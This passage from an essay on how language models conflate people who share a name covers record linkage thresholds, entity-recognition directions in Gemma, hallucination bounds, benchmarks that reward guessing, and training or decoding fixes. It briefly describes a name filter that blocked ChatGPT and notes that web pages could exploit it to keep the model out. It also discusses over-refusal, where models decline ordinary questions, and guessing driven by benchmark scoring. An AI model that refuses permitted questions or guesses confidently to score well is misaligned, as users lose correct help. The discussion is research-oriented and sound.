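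The threshold for merging can be higher still when there are several known candidates. Choosing the wrong Anna Berg misdescribes one woman and misses the other, so it may do more harm than a false merge when the right woman is not in the files. Suppose the penalty for choosing the wrong candidate is therefore 40 instead of 20. By Sadinle's formula, each percentage point of probability that belongs to another candidate then raises the threshold by one point. A 2% chance that the document concerns the lawyer would raise the threshold for merging it with the chemist's from 97.5% to 99.5%.

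The rule also depends on sound probabilities. Sadinle tested it on simulated files of 500 records in which only a tenth of the people appeared in both files. He set the penalty for leaving a record undecided at a tenth of the penalty for a missed match. Leaving some records undecided brought the share of correct links much closer to 100% with his Bayesian method. It helped little with the standard method, even at a nominal false match rate of 0.25%, because many false matches had received high weights. Chatbots may have a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts for GPT-4 in which the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

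### Asking, listing, declining or naming the person

Suppose 100 users ask a chatbot when Anna Berg was born. 93 of them mean the chemist and 7 mean the lawyer, about the same proportion as the 40 documents about the chemist and 3 about the lawyer. If the chatbot asks which woman they mean, all 100 have to reply. If it answers that the chemist Anna Berg, of Uppsala, was born in 1971, only the 7 who mean the lawyer have to write again. If it lists both women with their birth years, nobody has to write again.

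When only two people share the name and the fact is harmless, a list covering both is therefore hard to improve on. With twenty namesakes a list becomes tedious, and if one of them is far more prominent than the rest, it is better to answer about that person and say who they are. The description has to be specific enough for users who meant someone else to notice the mismatch, and "Anna Berg, who lives in Sweden" is too vague for that.

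Asking a question is better than listing the candidates when they are about equally likely or the fact is damaging. If the chemist has a fraud conviction and a user asks whether Anna Berg has a criminal record, a list places the lawyer's name next to the crime, as Google's warning did with Ashley MacIsaac's. If the model asks a question instead, it can leave the lawyer out unless the user is asking about her. The model should ask for a detail the user probably knows. An exact birth date is much stronger evidence of identity than an occupation, but few people know a stranger's birth date.

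Declining is right when the model has no reliable information about the person, for instance if the user asks about a dentist called Anna Berg. It is also useful when nobody is available to say which person is meant. A program that uses a model to fill in a database overnight can leave the field blank and flag it for a person to check, as Fellegi and Sunter intended.

None of these responses repairs a merge that has already happened inside the model. "The lawyer Anna Berg was born in 1971" names the person clearly but is still wrong. Naming the person exposes a substitution, in which the facts are right but belong to somebody the user did not mean, but it can make a conflation more convincing. Lists also leave out everyone the model has never read about. A user who means the dentist may pick the chemist because she is the closest option, so a good question includes "someone else" as a choice.

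### Familiar names

Models often answer when they should ask or decline, and part of the reason may be how they process familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

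They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. At the last token of a name, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The clearest directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name direction, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name direction.

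To find out whether these directions influence behavior, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the 2-billion-parameter chat model and changed its vectors as it read them:

- When they added the unknown-name direction, the model declined to answer almost every question. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.
- When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this direction, refusals became much rarer.
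- When they added the known-name direction, refusals fell slightly. In one example, the model invented facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, after declining to answer the same question without the change.

The added vectors were about twice the size of the model's own, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments therefore show that the directions can control refusal in small models, but they do not show how much of a current chatbot's behavior the directions explain.

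In 2025, Anthropic reported related work on the internal circuits of its model, Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default, but that circuits for a "known entity" could override this default, sometimes incorrectly.

This mechanism could easily go wrong with namesakes, because a name can be familiar even when the person is not. If a model has read 40 documents about the chemist, the name Anna Berg may activate the known-name direction when a user asks about the dentist. The model would then try to answer, but it has facts only about other women with that name. The problem could be worst for common names. Each additional Anna Berg in the training data makes the name more ambiguous but also more familiar, which could make the model less likely to refuse.

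That is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues compared known names with unknown ones, not two people with the same name. Words before the name could also change the signal. A direct test would take a model that has read only about the chemist and compare the signal along the known-name direction for "the chemist Anna Berg" and "the dentist Anna Berg". If the signal were equally strong for both, the model would be responding to the name rather than the person.

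### Facts seen once

A second explanation is that errors about birthdays are statistically linked to the share of birthdays that appear only once in training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this link for well-calibrated models. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more often.

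Their proof left out prompts and answers such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues included both in 2025. If s is the share of training examples whose question the data answers only once, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ again measures poor calibration. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples, perfect calibration and an s of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, slightly less than the 20% that the simple version of the result gives.

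Namesakes don't fit this theorem well. Suppose the training data gives the chemist's birthday once and the lawyer's birthday once, both under the name Anna Berg. The question "When is Anna Berg's birthday?" then has two answers in the data and no longer counts toward s, although the model has seen each woman's birthday only once. The theorem also assumes that each question has a single correct answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous questions. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cell phones. They suggest extending the theory to include such hidden context. The current theorem explains why a model invents a birthday, but not why it gives the chemist's birthday when asked about the lawyer.

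The bound applies only to models straight after pretraining. A model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Further training could teach them to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it.

### Tests that reward guessing

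Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise the score. If a test asks when Anna Berg was born, and the model gives a 93% probability that the question means the chemist, born in 1971, then answering "1971" has an expected score of 0.93, while asking "Which Anna Berg?" scores zero. Even at 5%, "1971" would be the best answer if every other answer were less likely. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. WhoQA, the earlier test with several George Washingtons, also counted it as a failure when GPT-3.5 asked which one the user meant.

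Such scores shape models because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) demonstrates the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered each question directly. In a second condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. Each model's rate of wrong answers can also be calculated from the published scores. The guessing rate in the table is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions.

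| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Guessing rate, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% | 61% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 42% | 14% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 36% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 30% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably welcome that tradeoff, but GPT-5 would drop on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. All four models have successors, so the rates are out of date.

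The proposed remedy is to subtract L points for each error and to state this penalty in the question. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. When the question stated the scoring, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

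This is the same boundary between merging and asking, expressed in different units. In the Anna Berg example, a correct merge avoids the loss of 0.5 from asking a question, while a false merge loses 19.5 more than asking would have. The ratio is 39, and a penalty of 39 gives the same 97.5% threshold. A model that is overconfident at a penalty of 9 would merge far too readily at a penalty of 39. A chatbot also has to estimate the stakes itself, because users rarely say how sure they want it to be.

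The SimpleQA figures don't separate out questions about people who share a name. One question gives the thirteen-word full name of the Mexican general Santa Anna, which leaves little doubt about who is meant. The consistency check may also work less well for conflation than for fabrication. A model that invents a birthday tends to give a different one each time, as Adam Kalai's three false birthdays illustrate, but a model that has attached the chemist's birth year to the lawyer may give 1971 every time and so pass the check.

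### Training models to decline or ask

Developers already fine-tune models to decline to answer some questions. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which says that training examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factual accuracy, and they point to similar training for Llama 3.1. They found the known-name and unknown-name directions in Gemma before this fine-tuning, and the same directions controlled refusal afterward. The fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed.

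If so, more training of the same kind may do little for namesakes. Examples with obscure names teach a model to decline when a name is unfamiliar, but a shared name is often familiar. The examples would have to keep the name the same and vary what the model should do:

| Question | Right response |
|---|---|
| When was Anna Berg born? | ask which one, or give both years |
| When was the lawyer Anna Berg born? | 1984 |
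| When was the dentist Anna Berg born? | say that it doesn't know |

The same three questions would make a useful test. A model that always answers gets only the second right, and one that always asks gets only the first. To get all three right, a model has to use the occupation as well as the name. A developer who scored only the first question could produce a chatbot that asks "Which one?" even when the user has already said which person they mean.

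### Too many questions

When a user's question includes a detail about the person, the model usually doesn't need to ask which person is meant. When a user wrote "the lawyer Anna Berg", the odds that they meant the lawyer were about 22 to 1. Asking 100 such users to confirm would interrupt about 96 of them unnecessarily and prevent about 4 wrong answers. If each question counts as 0.5 units of harm and each wrong answer as 20, asking all 100 users does 50 units of harm and prevents 88. If a wrong answer counts as only 1 unit, asking still does 50 units of harm but prevents only about 4. It therefore makes sense to ask before repeating a criminal conviction, but not before giving a graduation year.

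Even a system that chooses its questions well will mostly ask about people with common names. The two documents with a 96% probability of describing the same person agreed on every detail, but one person in a thousand had the name. If one in 10,000 had it, the probability would be 99.5%, and the program would merge the documents without asking. If one in 100 had it, the probability would be 68%. A woman with a common name therefore needs more documentation before a system will state facts about her with confidence. Accepting more false merges for her than for others would be worse. But if a chatbot declines to answer instead of asking which person is meant, users will learn almost nothing from it about many people with common names.

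The crudest form of abstention is a filter that blocks a name. Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). 404 Media found that the name triggered the error anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, and that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left did too. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also triggered it. OpenAI soon fixed the problem for David Mayer without explaining it, but several other names remained blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

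Nobody outside the company could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. In record linkage terms, the filter compared a single field, the name, and treated a match as proof of identity. A report in the AI Incident Database says that hundreds or even thousands of people may have the name, and all of them would have had trouble using ChatGPT. It adds that the filter could probably stop ChatGPT from reading any web page that contained a blocked name, so a page's owner could add one to keep ChatGPT out.

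A filter that also required a matching employer or town would not have affected most of the other David Mayers. It would have missed prompts that gave only the name, and in those cases a chatbot could ask which David Mayer the user means.

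## Training a model to keep people apart

Asking a user which Anna Berg they mean doesn't help if the model has already attached the chemist's birth year to the lawyer. To prevent that, developers would have to change the text the model learns from, how it learns, or how it picks an answer. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on people who share a name and measured whether such a change made it merge them less often. The evidence comes from experiments on related problems, most of which were designed to exclude namesakes.

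### Invented people with unique names

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, set the pattern for these experiments. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, wrote biographies with six facts about each, and trained small models on them. Later studies also kept names unique, including Zucchet and colleagues' and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). Unique names are sensible because they give every question exactly one right answer, but they also mean that these models never had to tell apart two people with the same name.

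The experiments do show that varied descriptions of a person help a model connect facts with that person's name. After training on the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, the model reproduced the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

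Repeating the full name also helped. In the basic version, each biography gave the full name once and began its other sentences with "he", "she" or "they". With five biographies per person, all giving the facts in the same order, a probe could predict the employer from the model's vectors just after the name in 5.5% of cases. Replacing every pronoun with the full name raised that to 98.1%. Without the repeated names, the model had learned to predict the employer from the details before it, such as the birth date and university. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", because a user who asks where someone works usually supplies only the name.

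The logic is less flawed for namesakes. If two women are named Anna Berg, the model should recall each one's employer from her name together with something like her birth year or occupation. Replacing "she" with "Anna Berg" in both women's documents would probably tie both employers to the same name, making them easier to recall but also easier to mix up. Replacing "she" with "the lawyer Anna Berg" might tie the employer to the occupation as well. That is a guess based on experiments in which nobody shared a name.

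### Two biographies under one name

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on namesakes, though it studied what happens when a model learns contradictory facts about one person. The researchers continued the training of four open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on invented biographies. A thousand people had two biographies each, which agreed on everything except the university or the employer. Another thousand had only one biography each.

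The researchers know that each pair of biographies describes one person, but the model lacks this information. Two biographies that list different universities for Niels Cavalli could just as well describe two men with that name. When prompted for the fact on which the biographies differed, each model gave the second biography's answer about half the time.

To find where the two answers compete, the researchers checked what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. They compared GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, with a copy trained without the contradictory biographies. Both models' predictions grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the copy's predictions continued to grow more certain, while those of the model trained on the contradictory biographies became less certain. The conflict also appeared in the last few layers of the other three models.

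Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the answer by changing individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. The most reliable method amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the other answer. It switched the answer in 84–99% of the invented conflicts, but in only 48–78% of conflicts over real facts that change or are disputed. No common set of heads seemed to settle conflicts in general. They suggest that separate circuits recall each fact and that the prompt determines which circuit is stronger.

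If that is right, a model could retain both women's birth years after training, and the word "lawyer" in a question could help it produce the right one. But this experiment can't show that, because the paired biographies have no other differences for a prompt to mention. They are also a poor imitation of two people, since a linkage program that found the same name, birth date, birthplace and major in both would merge them, and would usually be right. A version for namesakes would give the two biographies different birth dates, cities and occupations, and include one of these details in the question.

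### Writing the identity into the text

A more direct approach is to add the missing information to the training text. The table shows how several methods would change one sentence from the law firm's profile of Anna Berg.

| Method | What the model would read |
|---|---|
| No change | She was born in 1984. |
| Full name | Anna Berg was born in 1984. |
| Description | Anna Berg (lawyer, Malmö) was born in 1984. |
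| Identifier | Anna Berg (person 5207) was born in 1984. |
| Source | From a Malmö law firm's website: She was born in 1984. |
| Contrasting pair | The lawyer Anna Berg was born in 1984, and the chemist Anna Berg was born in 1971. |

Smaller models have used identifiers before. *Entities as Experts* (2020) describes a model with a separate memory entry for each of a million Wikipedia subjects. It was trained to choose the right entry at each mention, using Wikipedia's hyperlinks as the answers, but 88% of the mentions had no hyperlink. *A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory* (2022) labeled more mentions by matching names on a page to the page's own subject or anything the page linked to. This raised the number of labeled mentions from 249 million to 468 million, but it would also label a passing reference to the lawyer, on a page about the chemist, as the chemist.

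Another weakness of a bare number is that no user will ever type it, even though it separates the two women perfectly if it is correct. Before the model could use what it had learned about person 5207, something would have to work out that "the lawyer Anna Berg" means person 5207, which is the original problem again. A description, by contrast, consists of words that users might type. *Better Together* (2023), on models that fill gaps in Wikidata, added a description to any name that wasn't unique, and a number only if there was no description or the description didn't make the name unique.

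Hu and colleagues also rely on descriptions. When their program prompts GPT-5.1 for facts about a name, it includes a description of the intended person or thing, so that a question about the film *Munich* doesn't return facts about the city. The program took 70 days and $6,992 to build a database of 1.6 million subjects. That is cheap compared with training a large model, but the program labels a model's output rather than the text a model learns from. Labeling that text is a much larger job, judging by the five days of computation Gottesman and colleagues needed for Wikipedia alone. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained on such descriptions merges fewer people.

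### Adding the source

Labeling each document with its source takes far less work, because web collections usually record the source already. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the website's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaving it out for the last 10% so that the model also works when a user gives no source.

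The studies of this method measure how quickly a model learns. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw web addresses did as well on general tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained scores and labels did help, and that topic labels also helped when they came after the document, for the model to predict. Its researchers say they don't clearly understand why.

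The source could keep namesakes apart when they appear on different sites, such as a university's staff page and a law firm's profile. It doesn't help when the same newspaper has written about both women. It also has a low m-probability as a linkage field, because one person's documents are spread over many sites, so a model that relied on it heavily might split one person into several.

The recipe with domain names shortens the address of every Wikipedia article to the same few words. This removes the article's title, and Wikipedia uses titles such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)" to separate namesakes. It would therefore be better to test full addresses, which include the title.

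Even then, the labels might not help with short questions like "When was Anna Berg born?", which matter most. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with and without such labels. The labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones.

### Contrasting pairs

A contrasting pair puts both women in the same training example. Because they share a name, the model can use only the occupation to predict each birth year. In ordinary text, a model can often do well by ignoring the occupation, particularly if 40 of 43 documents concern the chemist. Editors of reference works already write such contrasts, for example at the top of an article that readers might confuse with another. Contrasting pairs are the most obvious remedy for overshadowing, but they too lack a direct test.

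Results with unique names suggest some conditions such training would have to meet, one of which concerns quantity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less, but learned about 80% of their facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

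This happens because a model has limited capacity, which goes to whatever most improves its predictions. Larger models have lower thresholds, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. But a few thousand contrasting pairs scattered through trillions of tokens could easily fall below whatever threshold applies. Gu and colleagues got around this by using fewer biographies and repeating them more often, or by adding shorter restatements of the same facts. For namesakes, that would mean choosing a limited number of pairs, perhaps those where a mistake would do the most harm, and repeating them in many wordings.

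The form of the examples also matters. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. Models trained on the biographies and questions mixed together scored over 38 percentage points higher on questions about the other half than models trained on all the biographies first. With mixed training, the models learned to recall a fact from the person's name and the kind of fact requested, both of which a question contains. So pairs should probably include questions, such as "When was the lawyer Anna Berg born?", alongside statements.

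Adding the pairs after the main training would take less compute but would be riskier. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damages what it has stored about others. A developer who used this method to separate the Bergs would have to check that it had not damaged what the model stored about everyone else.

Developers could also add text about the lawyer alone by rewriting her 3 documents into 40, which would reduce the ratio from 13:1 to 1:1. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend such rewriting for rare but important facts. But if one of the three documents is really about the chemist, the rewrites will repeat that error a dozen times in different words.

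### Amplifying the detail when answering

It is also possible to leave the training alone and change how the model picks its answer. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the law of overshadowing, developed a method for this called CoDA. It runs the model on the question twice, once as written and once with a word masked, and looks for a word that has too little influence on the result. It then scores each possible next token y as

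score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word masked)

and chooses the highest. Tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability are out of the running, and tokens that become plausible only in the full question get a similar score of their own.

Suppose the question is "In what year was the lawyer Anna Berg born?" and the model favors the chemist's year:

| Answer | Full question | "Lawyer" masked | Ratio |
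|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (the chemist) | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| 1984 (the lawyer) | 30% | 5% | 6 |

An ordinary model would answer 1971. CoDA answers 1984, because the word "lawyer" made that year six times as likely.

By Bayes' rule, this ratio measures how well each answer fits the detail, regardless of how likely the answer was beforehand. In record linkage terms, CoDA keeps the match weight of the detail and discards the prior. This correction helps when the detail is decisive and the model has given it too little weight, but it does harm when the detail barely distinguishes the candidates. If the question had asked about "Anna Berg, who lives in Sweden", the phrase might move 1971 from 91% to 90% and 1984 from 8% to 9%. The lawyer's year, 1984, would then have the higher score, although the phrase fits both women and the chemist is far more likely. CoDA tries to avoid this by applying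 the correction only where it detects overshadowing, so its accuracy depends heavily on that test.

The paper reports that the share of exactly correct answers rose by 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points on three datasets, compared with always choosing the most likely token. Each figure is the best result for that dataset from two 7-billion-parameter models.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Without CoDA | With CoDA |
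|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | recall the rarer of two random-token patterns | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap | end a familiar proverb with a different, requested word | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | follow a document in which a name has been changed | 8.5% | 26.8% |

None of these tasks involves namesakes, and only the first resembles a conflation in parametric memory. On that task, the model was still wrong about half the time. The method also recovered less as the popular pattern became more dominant, so it would help least where one namesake is far more famous. It needs no new training, but it requires extra runs of the model for every answer and access to the model's probabilities. It can only recover facts the model has stored. If the model never learned the lawyer's birth year, CoDA may promote a different wrong year.

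### Language models as record linkers

Descriptions, identifiers and contrasting pairs all require someone to decide which documents are about which woman. People could not do that for a web-sized collection, so the obvious choice is to use another language model.

*Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) describes a system that checks the identities of users of an Indian fantasy sports platform. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model first to divide names into their parts, and then to judge whether two names belong to the same person. The paper reports that the model judged 99.02% of 50,000 real pairs correctly, and that 99.95% of the matches it declared were correct. The company has stopped reviewing doubtful cases by hand.

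But the system's only input is the names. It can learn that "SinghKirtan" is Kirtan Singh and that Vipin is not Bipin, which prevents splits and some false merges. Given two records that both read "Anna Berg", it must return the same answer every time, whether they refer to one person or two.

The 99.95% figure also depends on the share of true matches in the test. The published results imply that about 85% of the test pairs were true matches and that the system wrongly accepted roughly 0.3% of the others. In a million new pairs with only 1,000 true matches, the same rates would give about 1,000 correct matches and 3,000 false ones. Three quarters of the declared matches would then be wrong, unless the new pairs were easier to tell apart than the ones in the test.

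*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes EnsembleLink, a method that retrieves a short list of candidates for each record and ranks them with several language models and two measures of spelling. One test used only name and birth year to match North Carolina voters who had moved with their new entries, which were mixed in with a million others. EnsembleLink matched nearly all of them, and so did Splink and another program built on Fellegi and Sunter's theory. The language models were far better when the same name appeared in different scripts, where the two spellings have almost no letters in common.

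A harder version of the voter test removed the true match for one voter in five. When the programs had to choose their cutoffs without labeled examples, the traditional ones did better than EnsembleLink. For namesakes, a missing match is the condition that matters most, because most people called Anna Berg have no entry in any list, and a program that looks for the best candidate will always find one. Fellegi and Sunter's approach also checks whether the best candidate is good enough.

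The evidence closest to the task still comes from Hu and colleagues, whose program compares descriptions as well as names. Nearly all of its merges under an identical name were correct, but 9 of 100 merges between different names were wrong. A labeling program would also have to avoid mistaking unknown people for celebrities with similar names. The models in *When the Text Is Silent* usually took a slightly altered celebrity name to mean the celebrity.

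### When the label is wrong

One objection to labels is that they make mistakes permanent. The race results list an Anna Berg born in 1984 but don't show which Anna Berg she is. If a program wrongly labels her "Anna Berg (chemist, Uppsala)", the training text will give 1984 as the chemist's birth year, with no sign that a program added the claim.

This is worse for the less famous woman because fewer documents are about her. If a program assigns 5% of documents to the wrong Anna Berg, then on average it will label 2 of the chemist's 40 documents as the lawyer's, along with 2.85 of the lawyer's own 3. About 41% of the documents labeled as the lawyer's would then be about the chemist, while less than 1% of those labeled as the chemist's would be about the lawyer. Even if the program were 99% accurate overall, about 12% of the documents labeled as the lawyer's would be about the chemist.

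The program would tend to make mistakes on the same kind of document, such as a news item with no details, and to make them in favor of the better-known person. Such mistakes would be less likely than random ones to cancel out over many documents. After training, the developer could correct a wrong label in the file but could not easily undo its effect on the model's weights.

The objection is strong against labeling every mention, but weaker against a program that may leave some unlabeled, as Fellegi and Sunter's rule leaves a possible link undecided. Such a program would label the law firm's profile but not the news item or the race results. The drawback is that the lawyer, whose documents are few and sparse, would get fewer labels than the chemist.

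Some descriptions can be drawn from a single document. A program could take "lawyer" and "Malmö" from the law firm's profile and repeat them beside the name throughout that profile. When a long article is cut into passages, each passage would still identify the person. The program could make mistakes within a document, such as attaching a pronoun to the wrong person, but it could not join the race results to the chemist's staff page, because it would never compare them. This is less ambitious than a global identifier, but it seems the safest place to start, since it adds only what the document's author has already written.

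### Identifiers for private people

Giving everyone an identifier would amount to building a register of private individuals. A common name offers some protection, because a stranger who searches for Anna Berg can't easily tell which race results, tenancy interviews and old addresses belong to the same person. A labeled collection would show them. The details that best separate namesakes, such as exact birth dates, are also among the most sensitive.

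A developer could limit identifiers to public figures, but if only the chemist had one, a program might assign the lawyer's documents to the chemist. A label such as "another Anna Berg" would avoid this without recording who the lawyer is. It marks the facts as not belonging to the chemist, which is enough for the model to avoid attributing either woman's record to the other.

A model that writes descriptions freely may also add details that aren't in the document. In Dasanaike's study, the best model used American voters' names and counties to guess their race, and was correct in up to 83.8% of cases. A labeling program should copy details from the text and never infer them.

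The opposite approach is to keep names out of training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organizations with placeholders that were consistent only within one document. A model trained this way can't use the shared name to connect the chemist's staff page with the lawyer's profile. The model almost lost the ability to answer questions from memory. But when it could read retrieved documents, it scored higher than an ordinary model of the same size (44.9% against 35.7% on one set of questions) and declined to answer more often.

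This approach gives up storing facts about people in the model's parameters to avoid merging them there, but two problems remain. If a search returns pages about both women and the program assigns placeholders by spelling, both could get the same placeholder in the prompt. The program also missed 10–13% of the names in the training text. The missed names were more likely to be rare, and people with rare names have the most to gain from having them removed.
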